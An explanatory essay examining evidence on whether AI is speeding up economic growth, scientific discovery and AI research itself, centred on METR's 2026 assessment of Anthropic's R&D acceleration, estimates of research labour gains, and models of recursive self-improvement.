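AI is spreading much faster than electric motors did. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Todd (2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) uses the revenue of leading AI companies as a rough measure of the value customers get. That revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd thinks competition keeps prices below the value of the product, so revenue probably understates AI's usefulness.

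OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year is still less than 0.1% of world output, which helps explain why AI's effect on growth is hard to see. That effect could become visible quickly. If revenue grew tenfold a year, it would be nearly 1% of world output after one year and 8% after two. Revenue could not keep growing at that rate for long without either much faster economic growth or a large shift of spending away from everything else.

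Employers have been adding few workers. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter and cut jobs in November. Mutikani suggests that higher productivity could explain why hiring was weak while output grew. However, hours worked were 0.2% higher than a year earlier.

The clearest effects are among young people in the occupations where AI can do the most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it saw no clear fall in the total number employed. A Statistics Canada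 study found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that other causes contributed. All three results are consistent with AI having begun to change hiring, but none shows it replacing workers in general, as the models of explosive growth require.

### Whether discoveries have accelerated

If AI speeds up growth through research, discoveries should accelerate before output does. METR collected records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms for *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) and looked for a change in pace around the start of that year.

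| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in cURL, a program for transferring data | 9 | 36 by late June |
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by early August |
| Security flaws reported in the Firefox browser | 210 | 342 by early August |
| New papers a month in combinatorics, a field of mathematics | 368 on average | 743 in July |

The discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply. AI companies or AI tools received credit for many of the new reports on cURL and OpenSSL, but for only a small share of those on Firefox. Many of the newly reported flaws in cURL were minor. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly than the number reported, though attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its discovery.

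In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. By August, researchers had used AI to solve three problems from well-known lists, too few to establish a trend, and the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. The study predates the autumn's proofs about fluid flow, approximation and algebraic complexity, so repeating it now would probably show a much clearer acceleration.

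METR saw no clear change in algorithms. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 on fixed hardware, with no sign of acceleration. Competitors racing to train small neural networks had used AI to set some recent records, but these improvements were not unusually large. METR found this puzzling, since AI systems had set new records on individual optimisation problems at trivial cost. It suggested that people may have spent far more on searching for security flaws, or that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret.

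*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers from a public research archive in June. Authors had become more productive since late 2022, mostly because more of them worked in large teams. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems, and the theorems did not contain fewer errors. The fastest growth was in papers about AI.

AI has accelerated discovery most where a computer can easily check the result, but most of the economy depends on discoveries that need physical tests. Security research also has a bottleneck, because reporting a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix.

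### The distance from a historic transition

The output of American non-farm businesses has grown by 2.7% a year since the end of 2019. At that rate, it doubles in 26 years. With explosive growth of 30% a year, it would double in less than three years.

The industrial revolution is a less demanding comparison. By Broadberry's figures, British output per person grew almost four times as fast after 1700 as before. A similar acceleration from today's 2% would mean growth of more than 7% a year, sustained for generations. US productivity growth has risen from 1.5% to 2.3% a year since the 2010s, and AI can account for only part of that increase.

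But ordinary growth today does not rule out a transition. British incomes rose so slowly while steam power and cotton mills spread that an economist with perfect statistics could easily have concluded that nothing unusual was happening.

Forecasts of a fast transition are easier to test. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, income per person grows by 4.2% a year in 2020, well above the actual rate since then, and by more than 6% by 2030. If AI is going to make the whole economy improve like the computer industry, the effect should appear in national accounts within about four years.

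## Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Forecasts of a fast transition often assume that AI will help improve AI. If it does, past trends are a poor guide, because human researchers produced them. Companies recruit and train people slowly, so research effort grew slowly. A developer whose AI systems could do research would add researchers by running more copies of a program, and each improvement would help produce the next, a process AI researchers call recursive self-improvement.

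### Returns to research

Economists usually describe research progress with an equation in which A is the level of a technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and R is research effort:

growth rate of A = c × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as researchers use up the easy ones.

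The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort when effort grows steadily. Chip makers doubled transistor density about five times for each doubling of their research effort, so their returns were about 5. Steady growth in effort produces steady growth in the technology, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

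Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling algorithmic efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

Roodman's equation for the world economy has the same form. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if the returns are above 1, and more time if they are below 1. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

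| Returns to research | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | about 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |

With returns of 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three and a half years. The result is most sensitive to returns near 1, where a modest difference determines whether the process fades or becomes explosive. Nobody can yet measure the returns to AI research precisely enough to tell which will happen. Estimates of algorithmic progress alone range from about twofold to 60-fold a year.

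### When computing for experiments is scarce

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If a developer runs ten times as many AI researchers but has no extra chips for experiments, each of them can run only a tenth as many. A common simplification, called a Cobb–Douglas function, gives labour L and experiment computing K equal importance:

R = √(L × K)

If K stays fixed while L rises in proportion to A, research effort rises only with the square root of A. Progress then speeds up without limit only if the returns to research are above 2. With returns of 1.25, each doubling of A takes 23% longer than the one before, whereas without the shortage of K each would take 13% less time.

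K is growing because developers keep buying chips, but better algorithms do not increase the number of chip factories. The bottleneck could also be stricter. If labour and experiments have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, then with experiments held fixed, ten times as much labour raises research effort only 1.8-fold, and unlimited labour only doubles it. AI could loosen this limit by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones, though some improvements show their full value only in large training runs.

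### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders have had little evidence on whether AI research is speeding itself up, because most details about AI development come from the companies themselves (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far.

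According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for just over eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

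Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the published version. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of the case, and METR says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

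The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Considering all the evidence, METR's staff judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

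METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Taken literally, this means AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. It also found that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

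In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the same document and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

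### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Her calculation has three steps, each with its own assumption.

1. Overall progress comes from training compute and better algorithms, and training compute has kept its old growth rate. Algorithms must then supply the whole increase. If they previously supplied half of the growth, they now have to improve three times as fast, and if they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
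2. Labour and experiment computing count equally, as in the square-root formula, and experiment computing has not sped up. Labour must then rise by the square of the gain in algorithms, which is 4- to 9-fold.
3. Ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the gain in labour today at perhaps 10-fold.

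Cotra uses "a tenfold gain" to mean that researchers work as if they had ten days for every day that passes. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done in an hour as one. Anthropic probably could not have achieved such a gain by hiring any number of people.

The result depends heavily on the first two assumptions. The table leaves out the third step and assumes that algorithms once supplied half of all progress.

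| Overall speed-up caused by AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Gain in labour if it counts for half of research effort | Gain in labour if it counts for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 2.0× |
| 1.7× | 2.4× | 5.8× | 3.7× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× | 5.2× |

METR's central figures roughly match the middle row. They imply a large gain in labour, but reaching Cotra's tenfold figure would require either a full doubling or a strong effect from the third step.

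Cotra notes that her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but this is weak support. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it gave little weight to a staff survey because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of judging such effects.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recently called even a fourfold gain very unlikely. It discusses a claim made in April about Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's strongest model. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work, meetings included, into every hour. A rise from under fourfold to tenfold in about half a year is possible, since the models improved a lot in that time, but it is also a reason to doubt the premises.

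Under the stricter formula, in which unlimited labour can only double research effort, no amount of extra labour could have made algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast. So if METR is right about AI's role, either experiments are less of a bottleneck in AI research than that formula implies, or AI has made experiments more useful.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her third assumption also weakens this extrapolation. If easy ideas run out faster, AI must be giving more help today, but the returns to research are also lower, which weakens the feedback loop. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted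 the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Other explanations for the faster progress

Anthropic's progress may have sped up for a reason that has little to do with AI doing research. In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued that the speedup might have the same cause as OpenAI's earlier one. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and both then continued at a steady rate. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were not good enough in 2024. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning, so Anthropic could have made the same gain a year later.

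If AI assistance were speeding up research across the industry, OpenAI's models should have had a second break by now, but the index shows none in 2026. Reinforcement learning can also produce gains of the required size, as the jump from GPT-4o to o3 showed.

The timing fits less well. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before Anthropic's trend break. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore requires that Anthropic expanded this kind of training well after starting it. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and the computing used for it. Those data could probably settle the question, but they aren't public. METR and nostalgebraist may also disagree less than they seem to, since METR accepts that other factors helped start the acceleration. They mainly disagree about why progress is still fast a year later.

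The way Anthropic's models improved allows a third explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a one-time jump when Mythos, a larger class of model, arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. On this reading, the speed-up was closer to 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and has reached twofold only recently. Mowshowitz finds that a jump with no change in speed fits Anthropic's public models, but not the unreleased ones that METR included.

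Hiring may also have helped. METR quotes eleven Anthropic researchers, two of whom mention hiring, one as the biggest factor. Another prefers an explanation that does not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

Future scores should help distinguish these explanations. If the cause is a delayed gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's scores would rise at a faster but constant rate, while a strong feedback loop would make the rate keep increasing.

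### How much of the research AI does

A more direct approach is to measure how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such a measure, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company calculated it. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI, from no involvement to full autonomy.

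By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. When AI leads a task, it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work, but it did none of it fully autonomously. Since Claude both gathered and graded the evidence, the change over six months is more informative than the exact percentage.

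The share of research work that AI does is also different from how much it speeds research up. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If a tenth of the work still went at its old pace, a tenfold gain would require AI to finish the rest instantly. Cotra's estimate is therefore hard to reconcile with the August figures unless AI also speeds up nearly all of the work that people still lead.

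Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa nevertheless argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase in code implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

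OpenAI's data from November show a similar contrast. Its researchers' use of coding tools had grown about tenfold since July and each contributor was changing about eight times as much code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. A LessWrong commenter in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) treats this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should have sped up its research by a similar amount. The argument has some force, and a shortage of computing power for experiments would explain the plateau. But researchers also make faster progress if they run the same number of better-designed experiments, which the count would not show.

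The same data show that AI helps much more with some tasks than others. OpenAI's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs and finished 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of AI use because research has many potential bottlenecks, and people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

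### Models of recursive self-improvement

Researchers have built several models to predict the effects of this feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, examines how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could sustain itself. A temporary feedback loop is much easier to produce than a lasting one. If the returns to research are below 1, AI assistance still speeds up progress for a while, but the gain fades unless people keep adding chips or staff.

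Most such models also depend on a forecast of how quickly AI takes over research tasks, and these forecasts differ by years. In February, Kwa described a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Project's model. Kwa's version predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's own measurements and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

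The recent data are too limited to choose between these dates. An S-curve through 1% in February and 26% in August would reach 92% as early as February 2027, six months after the last measurement. That curve has only two data points and assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over to AI than the first 26% were. Companies probably automated the easiest work first, and AI working alone still cannot do the parts of model training that METR considers most important. A model that treats all tasks as equally hard will therefore tend to predict full automation too early.

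### Effects outside AI laboratories

Faster research inside AI companies would make AI capable of other kinds of work sooner, but it would not directly speed up adoption. Suppose that at the old pace of progress, AI would be able to do a certain job in ten years, and firms would need another ten to adopt it. Doubling the pace of AI research would cut the total from 20 years to 15. Even infinitely fast research would still leave ten years of adoption, unless better models also made AI easier to adopt.

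More efficient algorithms could also lower the cost of AI work. If a program needs half as much computation, existing chips can do twice as much work without new power stations or chip factories. If AI research keeps speeding itself up, AI workers could therefore become cheap much sooner than the trend in chip prices suggests. This would matter most for office work, since cheaper computation does little to lower the cost of a robot's motors or a building's concrete.

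AI research is also unusually easy for AI to speed up. The experiments run on computers, a program can score many of the results, and the researchers know AI tools especially well. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks like these, and Lorica doubts that the estimate applies to more complex work. A doubling of progress at Anthropic is therefore no evidence of a similar gain in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development.

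Faster AI research would not add much to economic growth directly. AI companies' revenue is still such a small share of world output that doubling the pace of their research would not visibly change national accounts. Growth would speed up only once other firms used the resulting models to produce more.
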